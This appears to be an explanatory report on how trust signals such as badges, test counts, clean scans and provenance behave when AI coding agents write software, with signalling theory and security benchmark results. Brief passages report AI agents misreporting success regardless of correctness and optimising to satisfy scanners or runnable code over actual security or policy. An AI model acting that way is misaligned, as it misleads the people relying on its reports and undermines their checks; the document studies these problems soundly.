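# Trust signals and quality claims on software written mostly by AI coding agents

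## What trust signals are and how agent-written software acquires them

A trust signal is anything visible about a piece of software that people use to judge its quality without inspecting the code. A green "build passing" image on a project's page is a trust signal. So is a star count, a security score out of ten, or a maker's statement that all the tests pass. People lean on such cues because reading code takes hours and most users of software cannot read it at all. Developers do it too: Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, in *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, describe them inferring the quality of projects from what they can see on profile and repository pages. (A repository is the online folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes.)

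These signals developed when people wrote the code, but coding agents now write much of it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Agent-written software is software whose code came mostly from such agents, regardless of any human review. Anthropic's *Overview* of its agent, Claude Code, also lists writing tests and release notes among the jobs people can hand over. The agent that writes the code can therefore also produce, in the same hour, much of the material strangers will use to judge it.

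### One application from prompt to package

This example is invented, but current tools carry out every step. A volunteer at a neighbourhood tool library wants a website where members log in and see what they have borrowed. She describes it in a paragraph to a coding agent that works in her repository on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The agent writes a login page, a search box, a page for each loan, 48 tests and a README, the text file that serves as the project's front page.

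A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result. When tests fail, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code*, the agent reads the errors, fixes the code and reruns the tests until they all pass. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) describes a similar routine for Copilot, GitHub's own agent. Copilot runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that checks for style and common mistakes, and tries to fix any problems before it asks for review. So all 48 tests pass by the time the volunteer looks. The agent puts that figure in the README, where it becomes a self-reported metric, meaning a quality figure that comes from the software's maker or from the agent that wrote it. But the agent also chose the tests, and the README would give the same figure if they checked almost nothing.

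Security scanning follows the same pattern. A scanner searches code for known weaknesses, usually without running it (static analysis). GitHub already scanned Copilot's code, and in June 2026 it extended the checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, analyses the new code. Other checks compare newly added dependencies (outside packages that the code relies on) with a database of known problems, and look for passwords and keys left in the files. If any check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing its work.

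CodeQL raises one alert for the tool library's application because the search box puts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, which lets visitors add commands of their own. The agent rewrites the search box, and the next scan is clean. The repair does make the application safer, but the volunteer sees only the result. With Copilot, GitHub keeps the details of the analysis in a session log that she would have to open.

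The agent submits all this as a pull request, a proposed change to a project, which a maintainer reviews and merges or rejects. GitHub requires a human to merge Copilot's pull requests. The person who asked for the work can't approve it, so if the repository requires an approving review, someone else has to review it. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents warns that generated code may contain vulnerabilities and tells users to review and test it carefully. The tool library's repository has only one member and doesn't require an approving review, so the volunteer scrolls through the two thousand lines, tries the login page, and merges the pull request.

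The project's history now lists the agent as the author of the change and her as co-author. This listing is an AI label, a statement that AI helped write the code. Such labels also appear in pull requests, READMEs and tool displays.

A badge is a small image or mark on a project page that shows a property a service computes or the maintainer declares. A service computes the volunteer's first badge. GitHub's *Adding a workflow status badge* describes this kind of badge as showing whether a workflow is currently failing or passing. Here, the workflow is the automated run that builds and tests the application.

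Her second badge comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* (Wheeler, 2026) describes how to earn it. The badge site inspects the repository and fills in what it can of a checklist. The maintainer marks the remaining items as met, unmet or not applicable, and earns the first-level badge when the checklist reaches 100%. Wheeler calls the claims "mostly self-assertions", though automation can override some false ones and anyone can read the answers. A file in the repository can also propose answers for the maintainer to accept, and an agent can write that file.

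Finally she publishes the application on npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. She includes a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build system produced the software. A stranger who runs a tool library in another town finds the package and sees a green check mark beside the version number. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the mark means that the package came with provenance, and clicking it leads to the build environment and the exact version of the source. He also sees two badges, 48 passing tests and a few dozen stars, and he installs the package.

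### The flaw in the loan pages

Every loan page's address ends in a number. A logged-in member who changes 118 to 119 sees somebody else's loan, with that person's name and phone number. The application checks who the member is but not whether they may see that loan. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes authentication, which establishes identity, from authorization, which determines what a given identity may access.

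The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. MITRE distinguishes this from a weakness, a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. CWE numbers identify types of weakness. CWE-89 is the kind of database injection that CodeQL caught in the search box, and CWE-639 covers getting at another user's records by changing an identifier. CVE numbers identify individual published vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Terminology* says this lets several parties discuss a vulnerability and know they mean the same one. NIST, the US standards agency, adds CWE types to CVE records in its national database.

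The loan-page flaw belonged to a CWE type as soon as the agent wrote it. It will have no CVE number until somebody finds and reports it, because the CVE catalogue covers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. If a new package has no CVE entries, it may be sound, or nobody may have looked for flaws.

The scanner missed the flaw for a reason that MITRE gives under "business logic", a popular term it discourages. Some operations are wrong only under an application's own rules, and automatic analysis may miss them because they produce no clear errors in the code. Fetching loan 119 from a database looks ordinary unless one knows that loans are private.

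Ground truth is the best available answer to whether code is insecure, and it comes from a working exploit, a security test or expert judgement. In this case, getting it takes five minutes. A tester logs in as one member, requests another member's loan and checks what comes back. Judging how good a scanner is requires comparing its alerts with ground truth. Comparing them with a second scanner's alerts shows only how far the two scanners agree, and both may have missed a flaw in the loan pages.

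### Counting a scanner's errors

Suppose that somebody establishes the ground truth for 100 small web applications and then runs one scanner over all of them, with these invented results:

| | Scanner raises an alert | Clean scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Secure programs | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of programs in the sample that are insecure, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall, the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure, is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

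Precision matters to a developer deciding whether to spend an afternoon on an alert. Someone installing a package with a clean scan needs to know how often such packages are insecure anyway. Here, 16 of the 70 programs with clean scans are insecure, or about 23%. That figure depends on the base rate as well as on the scanner. A scanner that never raised an alert would give all 100 programs a clean scan, and 40 of them would be insecure.

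The table also counts programs, not individual flaws, which matters when an agent repairs whatever the scanner finds. The tool library's application started in the top left cell, as flagged and insecure. After the agent fixed the search box, the application moved one cell to the right, because its scan was clean but it was still insecure. Suppose agents clear all 30 alerts in this way, and half of the 24 flagged insecure programs turn out to have a second flaw that the scanner cannot detect. The number of insecure programs falls from 40 to 28. But all 100 programs now have a clean scan, so a clean scan no longer distinguishes one program from another, and the share of programs with clean scans that are insecure rises from 23% to 28%.

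### What is measured, who vouches, what it costs to fake

Any trust signal can be sorted by asking what is measured, who vouches for it, and what it costs to fake.

| Signal | What is measured | Who vouches for it | What it costs to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed build badge | Whether the latest automated run succeeded | The build service | Little: a run that checks almost nothing also passes |
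| Self-declared badge | Answers to a checklist | Mostly the maintainer | A few false answers, which anyone can read |
| Star count | How many accounts marked the project | The hosting site, for the count only | The price or trouble of extra accounts |
| Repository score | Visible features and practices of the project | The scoring service | Some setup work on files and settings |
| Clean scan | Absence of the patterns the scanner knows | Whoever ran the scanner | Little, if the maker picks the scanner and its settings |
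| AI label | Whether AI helped write the code | The tool or the developer | Nothing: adding or deleting a line of text |
| Test count | How many tests pass | The maker or the agent | A prompt asking for more tests |
| Signed release with provenance | Which source and build system produced the package | The build platform | High: a break-in at the platform or a stolen account |
| Outside audit | What independent reviewers found in one version | The auditors, by name | High: a forged report, or auditors willing to risk their name |

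*Badges on npm packages*, by Carnegie Mellon's STRUDEL research group, divides badges into assessment signals and conventional signals. For an assessment signal, a third-party service computes some property of the project. A conventional signal simply gives information or states an intention. The distinction is useful, but a visitor cannot always tell the two apart by eye. Shields.io, a service that draws badges, will make one with any text the maintainer chooses. The example in its *Static Badge* documentation is "build-passing-brightgreen", which produces a badge that looks much like a computed build badge but is not connected to any build. The visitor has to check where the image comes from to know which kind it is.

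A repository score is a number computed from a project's visible features and practices. SourceRank, from the package index Libraries.io, and OpenSSF Scorecard are two examples. Scorecard rates a project from 0 to 10 on each of a series of checks and combines the results. OpenSSF describes the checks as heuristics with false positives and false negatives, and says Scorecard does not aim to be a definitive report. In its sample output, a repository gets 7.9 out of 10 overall with zeros on six checks, including those for a security policy and a static analysis tool.

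Agents most change the effort it takes to produce these signals. Writing 48 tests, a security policy and a tidy README used to take a developer several evenings, so their presence was at least a sign that somebody had put in the time. An agent produces them on request, and the person asking need not intend to deceive anyone, as the volunteer at the tool library did not. A clean scan can also be weak evidence, since GitHub lets a repository's administrators turn off individual checks, for example when CodeQL takes too long. "No alerts" means little unless the reader knows which scanner ran and on what. The AI label differs from the other signals because it concerns who wrote the code rather than how good it is, and some agent-written code has no label.

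### Working, secure and authentic

Readers of trust signals often confuse whether code works, whether it is secure, and whether it is authentic. Code works if it does what its users want, is secure if an attacker cannot use it to do harm, and is authentic if it came from the source and builder it names. The tool library's application works and is authentic, but it is insecure. Its 48 tests are evidence that it works. They show that every loan page opens, as it should, but none checks whether the wrong account can open one. The scan is evidence about security, but only for the patterns it can detect. The green check mark on npm is evidence only of authenticity.

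Of the three, authenticity is probably the easiest to mistake for a broader guarantee, because it is shown with a green mark and backed by cryptography. The organizations that promote provenance are explicit about its limits. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user, says it does not cover code quality. It also does not cover the honesty of the producer, and gives the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that an attestation does not guarantee security, and adds that generating one brings no benefit unless somebody verifies it. OpenSSF's *Build provenance for all package registries* notes that build provenance identifies the build system but does not try to tie a package to a verified human or establish anyone's intent. An attestation on an agent-written package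 therefore does not show whether a person ever read the code.

Provenance does link a package to its source. According to SLSA, without that link users cannot be sure that the code they run is the code that somebody scanned. SLSA's example is the event-stream attack, in which an attacker published a malicious version of a dependency with no matching change in its source. Provenance would have exposed the mismatch. The link lets users apply the results of a source scan or audit to the package, but the package also inherits the source's flaws. The stranger who checks the tool library's attestation will find that it is valid and identifies the exact version of the source, but that version lets any member read any other member's loans.

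## What theory predicts about badges, certificates and clean scans

The stranger who installed the tool library's package could not tell whether its maker was careful. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, at first for job applicants and used cars. Their models describe when a visible mark is evidence of hidden quality, so they suggest which trust signals coding agents will weaken.

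### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see their education and pays educated applicants more. Education takes time, money and effort, and Spence's critical assumption is that less productive people must spend more of these to get it. Without that difference, every applicant would face the same trade-off and make the same choice, so the employer would learn nothing from their education.

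In his worked example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. Workers worth 1 do better without education if 1 > 2 − y, and workers worth 2 do better with it if 2 − y/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y is between 1 and 2. Education makes nobody more productive. It works as a signal only because the more productive workers gain by getting it and the others don't, so each round of hiring confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are worth more.

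The same reasoning applies to the makers of software, meaning the people or firms that publish it. A signal separates careful makers from careless ones if

careful maker's cost < benefit of the signal < careless maker's cost

Suppose a badge that requires a thorough test suite and documentation brings a project users and contributors worth 10 units to its maker. A careful maker already has most of the tests, and the rest takes 4 units of effort. A careless maker would have to start from nothing and fix whatever problems the tests reveal, which would take 15. The careful maker gains 6 from the badge and the careless maker would lose 5, so only careful makers display it.

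Now suppose both makers use a coding agent to write tests and documentation, which cuts the careful maker's cost to 1 and the careless maker's to 3. The careful maker gains 9 and the careless maker gains 7, so both get the badge. If 60 in 100 makers are careful, then 60 in 100 badge holders are too, and a user learns nothing from the badge about whether a maker is careful. The careless maker's cost is still three times as high, but it is no longer high enough to deter them from getting the badge.

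Requiring more tests doesn't raise either maker's costs much when an agent does the work, because asking for 200 tests takes about as long as asking for 50. If costs did rise in proportion, a badge that required four times as much testing would cost careful makers 4 and careless makers 12, and it would separate them again. Users could also come to value the badge less, but the effect might not last. If its benefit fell to 2, only careful makers would get it. The badge would then be informative, so users would value it again and careless makers would return.

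### What happened when writing became cheap

The clearest evidence that AI can break a signal in this way comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click data to see how long the worker had spent on it. Before large language models were widely used, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once the models were widely used, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted successful completion.

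Galdin and Silbert then fitted a version of Spence's model to the earlier data and simulated the same market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The actual effect on the platform looks milder. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the April 2023 launch of an AI proposal-writing tool on Freelancer.com. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they call that result preliminary.

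Cui and colleagues did find that the signal weakened, with the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer falling by 52%. It fell even for proposals written without the tool, which employers could not tell apart from the others. People who still wrote carefully by hand therefore lost some of the benefit. The correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%, and the paper points out that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

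Open-source maintainers are losing a similar signal. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examines the AI policies of 209 projects and treats code review as a signalling problem. The work of producing a plausible patch used to be evidence that the patch was good and, for a newcomer, that the contributor was worth teaching. With AI, the patch takes less work, and so do its description, its tests and the replies to reviewers' questions. One maintainer quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) could once tell from the mistakes in a patch what had confused the contributor, but now "these gaps are smeared by LLM".

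Reviewers do not seem to want to fall back on reputation as the employers did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. They said that when newcomers submit AI-written pull requests, they value visible participation in the review above profile reputation alone. But these are self-reports, whereas the Freelancer.com data recorded what employers actually did. Participation may also stop being informative if an agent can write the replies.

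### Signals that stay costly to fake

Even when text takes little effort to produce, a signal remains useful if a careless maker cannot get it by producing more text. An outside audit is the best example. When auditors choose their own tests and attack the software themselves, a careless maker has to improve the software by fixing its flaws to earn a good report. Trockman and colleagues describe assessment signals as ones that use up the quality they represent, so they are harder to produce for anyone with less of that quality. A test coverage badge fitted that description when developers wrote the tests. When an agent writes them, the badge service still calculates coverage correctly, but the tests took almost no effort to produce.

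A project's age is also hard to fake. Spence distinguished signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they cannot, and he counted age as an index. An agent can write a project in an afternoon but cannot give it five years of releases and answered bug reports. However, somebody can still buy an old project along with its history.

Provenance is harder to classify. An attestation is difficult to forge, so it distinguishes a genuine package from an imitation, but a careless maker can get a genuine one as easily as a careful maker can. Spence allowed that the difficulty of obtaining a signal can depend on one kind of capability and not another, so the same signal may be informative for one purpose and useless for another.

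Reliable signals can also go unused. Trockman and colleagues note that people tend to prefer a signal that is easy to read over a more reliable one that takes effort to assess. For example, someone choosing software may rely on a badge, which takes a second to read, instead of an audit report that takes an hour.

### Who applies for a certificate

Certificates are also open to adverse selection, because makers choose whether to apply. Adverse selection occurs when the people with the worst hidden qualities are the most eager to take part, as when bad drivers buy more insurance than good ones.

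Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used Bayes' rule to work out when a certificate should raise a user's confidence. If s means that a site has the certificate and t that it is trustworthy, the condition is

P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

A certificate signals trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. A mark that everyone gets fails this condition. For example, the agents in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) almost always reported success, whether or not their solution was correct, so their reports carried hardly any information.

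Edelman tested the condition on TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. He took about half a million popular sites from the records of a large US internet provider and judged their behavior using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to each site with a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman ran the same test on BBBOnLine, a rival seal.

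| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Complex sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but the difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail. BBBOnLine's sites did better, but that result rests on only three untrustworthy sites and is not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow. It had issued 631 certificates in all and later closed the programme to new applicants.

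TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep the seal. Turning applicants away also doesn't guarantee an informative certificate. Suppose a fifth of 600 careful makers and half of 400 careless ones apply, giving 120 careful applicants and 200 careless ones. If the certifier rejects a quarter of the careless applicants and none of the careful ones, 150 of the 270 certificate holders (56%) are careless, compared with 40% of all makers.

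The study has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and he judged sites by SiteAdvisor's standards rather than TRUSTe's. He also found that the certified group got worse over time, from no bad sites among 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, but only by assuming that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. Edelman suggests that the seal stays worth buying because some users are slow to learn to ignore it and others never do.

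The parallel with software badges is imperfect, because websites sought the TRUSTe seal deliberately and paid up to $7,999 a year for it. An agent can help fill in a free, self-declared badge for any project it works on. If agents come to do that routinely, projects with badges should end up much like those without them, rather than worse.

### How much a clean scan lowers the risk

A clean scan has to meet the same condition as a certificate: secure programs must get one more often than insecure programs do. Let b be the base rate, r the scanner's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of secure programs that it flags. Of all programs, a share b(1 − r) are insecure and get a clean scan anyway, and a share (1 − b)(1 − f) are secure and get one. So the chance that a program with a clean scan is insecure is

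P(insecure | clean scan) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If 40 of 100 programs are insecure, a strong scanner with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate gives clean scans to 8 insecure programs and 54 secure ones. A weak scanner with 5% recall and a 3% false alarm rate gives clean scans to 38 insecure programs and about 58 secure ones. The person installing a program sees "no alerts" in both cases, but the chance that the program is insecure is 8/62, or about 13%, with the strong scanner and about 40% with the weak one, the same as with no scan.

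| Base rate | Insecure after a clean scan, strong scanner | Insecure after a clean scan, weak scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 40% | 13% | 40% |
| 70% | 34% | 70% |

When a scanner's recall equals its false-alarm rate, the formula returns the base rate, so high recall alone is not enough. For example, a scanner that flags 80% of insecure programs and 80% of secure ones does not help distinguish between them. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that alerts were barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code.

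Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies Bayes' rule to systems that watch for break-ins. The false-alarm rate limits how well those systems perform, because attacks are so rare that false alarms can outnumber real ones. For clean scans, when 40% of software is flawed, missed flaws matter more. Removing every false alarm from the strong scanner would lower the chance that software with a clean scan is flawed only from 13% to 12%, while raising the scanner's recall from 80% to 90% would lower it to 7%.

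All of this assumes that the scanner's recall is the same on this code as it was in testing. That assumption fails if an agent has already fixed everything the scanner can find.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". On this view, optimising against a measure will weaken its connection with what people care about.

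El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when optimising a measure should stop serving the goal behind it. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask how well M tracks G among the top-scoring options. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation fades very slowly. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation can drop to zero, so that further optimisation achieves nothing, or turn negative, so that it does harm. By their rough rule for such errors, a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal is safe for picking the top half of the options, but picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which the measure stays informative under optimisation, so the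 law is best read as a tendency that depends on the errors.

The errors that matter with a scanner are the flaws it cannot detect. In a *SecureForge* (2026) experiment, a model writes code, static analysis reports the lines with errors, and the model rewrites it. This repeats until the scanner finds nothing or the retries exceed 36. Every program that succeeds has a clean scan. As with the 100 web applications earlier, the programs may be safer than before, but the scan no longer distinguishes between them.

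This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, agents working in a business system got an error whenever their code was malformed but usually none when it broke a company policy, and they ended up optimising for code that ran.

### Testable predictions

Researchers can check each of these predictions against ground truth or against what users do.

- Test counts, documentation and other signals that an agent can write should track quality less closely in agent-written projects than they did before coding agents. If the old correlations hold up, cost was not what made these signals informative.
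- Badges whose issuers check something the maker cannot cheaply supply should track quality better than self-declared ones. Where makers seek out an unchecked badge, its holders may even do worse than other projects.
- If a scanner's recall is close to its false-alarm rate, working exploits should succeed about as often against programs with clean scans as against the whole sample.
- When agents repair code against one scanner, its alerts should fall faster than the number of exploitable flaws.
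- Where raising a score costs less than the score brings in, some makers should be manipulating it.
- Users who notice that a signal has weakened should turn to track records, at newcomers' expense. If Edelman is right about slow learners, many others will go on trusting the signal long after it has stopped being informative.

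## Controlled tests of how often AI-written code is vulnerable

Judging how much assurance a clean scan provides requires knowing how often AI-written code is vulnerable. Most published estimates come from controlled tests, in which researchers give several models the same programming tasks and grade the results. The share of insecure programs ranges from about one in eight to more than four in five, depending on the test and the system. Much of that variation comes from differences in tasks and grading methods.

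### How a controlled test works

Researchers usually choose a type of flaw first, such as the SQL injection in the tool library's search box, and then write a task in which a careless programmer would introduce it. A function that adds two numbers would be a poor test, because there is hardly any way to write it insecurely.

Test designers also decide what to tell the model about security. Most tests leave security out of the prompt because someone asking for a search page rarely mentions injection attacks. Some add a general reminder or name the flaw to avoid.

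Researchers then have to grade the code, and expert reading is too slow for thousands of programs. The alternatives are scanners, security tests and live exploits. A scanner misses the flaw in the tool library's loan pages, but a security test and a live exploit both catch it. The security test is a short program written by someone who knows that loans are private. It calls the loan code as one member, requests another member's loan and checks that the request is refused. The live exploit starts the whole application, logs in and tries to open another member's loan page.

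Scanners are popular because one scanner can grade any number of tasks, though it can miss real flaws and flag safe code. Tests and exploits have to be written for each task. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a real flaw, but a failed one rules out only that attack, so exploit grading tends to undercount flaws. Graders also need to check that the program works, because a loan page that shows everyone an error message leaks no data and would pass a test of security alone.

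### Tests that scanners grade

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in which Pearce and colleagues tested a version of GitHub's Copilot that completed code as a developer typed. They gave it unfinished C and Python programs based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. About 40% of the results had at least one vulnerability, according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), which built on the same scenarios.

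Morkonda and colleagues gave seven tools, including Claude 3, GPT-4o and Gemini, 81 plain-English requests for Python code. One request was for a function that opens an image using a filename supplied by a website visitor. Gemini's version passed the name straight to the file system, so a visitor could request the server's password file instead. IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks paths outside the image folder.

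All seven tools produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The severity result was almost inevitable, because the researchers rated each flaw by its type and 11 of their 12 types rate high or critical. They graded the code mainly with CodeQL, but it found no instances of six of the types, so they used GPT-4o to look for those. GPT-4o therefore graded some of its own code. The tools date from around 2024, so the study is weak evidence about current models.

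The most widely quoted figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) sets out the design. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw:

- SQL injection
- cross-site scripting, where a page displays untrusted text in a way that lets it run as code in other visitors' browsers
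- log injection, where an attacker's text can forge entries in a program's log files
- weak cryptography

In each task, a comment describes what a function should do, and the model completes the function. A secure and an insecure version would both work, and the comment doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the completed code.

Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that in the first round of tests, in July 2025, more than 100 models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate was 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in July 2026. In the newest round, from late October, the average rose to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode (2026) called these results the first meaningful gain since 2025.

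Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, set out the pass rates by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Models do well where the safe version follows a familiar pattern. Cross-site scripting often has a standard fix, and Vonk suggests that newer models have seen more code that uses it. Preventing log injection requires tracing a visitor's input through the application to the log file, and models have barely improved at that.

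Vonk also noticed that Veracode's headline rates don't match the averages of its rates by type of flaw. The four October rates average 50.4%, against a headline of 62%, and the July rates average 49%, against 56%. With equal numbers of tasks for each type, the average and the headline should agree, so Veracode may be weighting the results or pooling different sets of models. Between July and October, the average rose about one point, while the headline rose six. The number of models also went from 11 to 18, so some of the headline gain may come from stronger models joining the list.

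Veracode's commercial interest matters because its own product is used to determine what counts as a vulnerability. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-tier model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without one. If the same scanner is also used to grade the outcome, that result is nearly guaranteed, because the model can fix whatever the scanner reports.

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, covered many more types of flaw. Flood gave 730 prompts, spanning 27 programming languages, to 27 setups made up of 23 models and a few coding applications. The prompts read like ordinary work requests, and none mentions security. IOActive's 72 automatic detectors, which also use static analysis, gave each program 2 if it was secure, 1 if its protection was incomplete and 0 if it was vulnerable.

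The average score was 58.9%, and 31.6% of programs got no points. Code for setting up cloud servers did much worse than the rest, at 40.5%. OpenAI's Codex application with an added security skill (a set of instructions for the agent) scored highest, at 83.8%, with 90 of its 730 programs vulnerable. These figures are uncertain because the paper's summary and introduction give different values for several of them. For example, the share of vulnerable Python programs is 43.4% in one and 33.7% in the other.

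### What "45% of AI code is vulnerable" means

Veracode's first result was that models failed 45% of tasks it had chosen because they tend to lead to one of four flaws. People often shorten this to "45% of AI code is vulnerable", but Veracode didn't sample the code that people ship, and those flaws may not be possible in most of that code.

Suppose an agent writes an application with 1,000 functions, and 100 of them handle data in a way that could produce one of the four flaws. If the agent gets 45 of those 100 wrong, its failure rate on them is 45%, but only 4.5% of all the functions are vulnerable. The same failure rate can understate the share of applications that are vulnerable. If a small application has ten such functions, and each has an independent 45% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%.

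The mix of tasks matters as much as their number. At the October pass rates, a model would fail about 14% of the time if it wrote only database queries and encryption, and about 85% of the time if it wrote only web pages and logging code. Veracode gives each type of flaw equal weight, which is sensible for a benchmark, but no real project has that mix. Shipped code may also have been reviewed and repaired. A user therefore can't use 45%, or the newer 38%, as the base rate for an npm package in the clean-scan formula.

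### Attacking the finished program

*BaxBench*, a benchmark Vero and colleagues published in 2025, grades code by attacking it. In each task, a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests from users who may not be trustworthy. The benchmark has 392 tasks, covering 28 scenarios in each of 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web applications) across six programming languages.

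Suppose, for example, that a model has to write a calculator service in Python. The specification describes one web address that accepts an arithmetic expression as text and returns its value, or an error if the text isn't valid arithmetic. The shortest solution passes the text to eval, a built-in function that runs any Python expression and returns the result.

The functional test starts the server, sends "2 + 3 * 4" and checks that the result is 14, then sends "2 +" and checks for an error. The program passes both checks. Next, the exploit sends Python code that would create a file on the server. If the file appears, an attacker could run other commands the same way, so the program counts as correct but insecure. The flaw is code injection (CWE-94). A program that accepts only numbers, brackets and operators would return an error to the exploit and count as both correct and secure.

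Running an exploit against the code avoids some arguments about what counts as a flaw, because the exploit succeeds only if the code is vulnerable. A scanner might flag every use of eval, even one where the program has already rejected all input except arithmetic.

*BaxBench* found that even the best model's solutions were incorrect or insecure 62% of the time. On average, around half of the correct solutions were insecure. These figures predate the models of late 2026.

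In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two full coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads, search and administrator controls. The prompts listed the features and left the security settings to the agents. They then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. They concluded that the headline scores mostly reflected the framework, which makes sense if some frameworks block common attacks by default. With only 12 sessions, the study is too small to rank the two agents.

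### Agents in real repositories

Most work on software consists of changes to existing code, which single functions and new backends don't test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 such changes. (Vibe coding means describing what one wants to an agent and barely reviewing the code.)

Each task came from a public Python project whose developers had once added a feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. The researchers returned to the version before the fix and removed the feature. An agent then wrote a request for the missing feature that described what it should do but not how to make it safe. The agent under test had to build the feature, and it could run the code and revise its work. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

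Two sets of tests grade the result. The project's existing tests check that the feature works, and the tests that accompanied the original fix check that the vulnerability is absent. These security tests can be too narrow and reject a secure solution because it differs from the original fix, so the researchers checked each one by hand and revised those that were too narrow.

One task comes from Django, a widely used web framework, and asks for a function that checks passwords. Checking a password takes a noticeable amount of time, so Django's secure version does similar work even when an account has no usable password. An agent's version returned immediately in that case. It accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed.

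Of the 12 combinations of agent and model, SWE-agent, an open-source agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks. It produced working solutions for 57.0% of tasks and solutions that were both working and secure for 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. No combination produced working and secure solutions for more than 12.9% of tasks.

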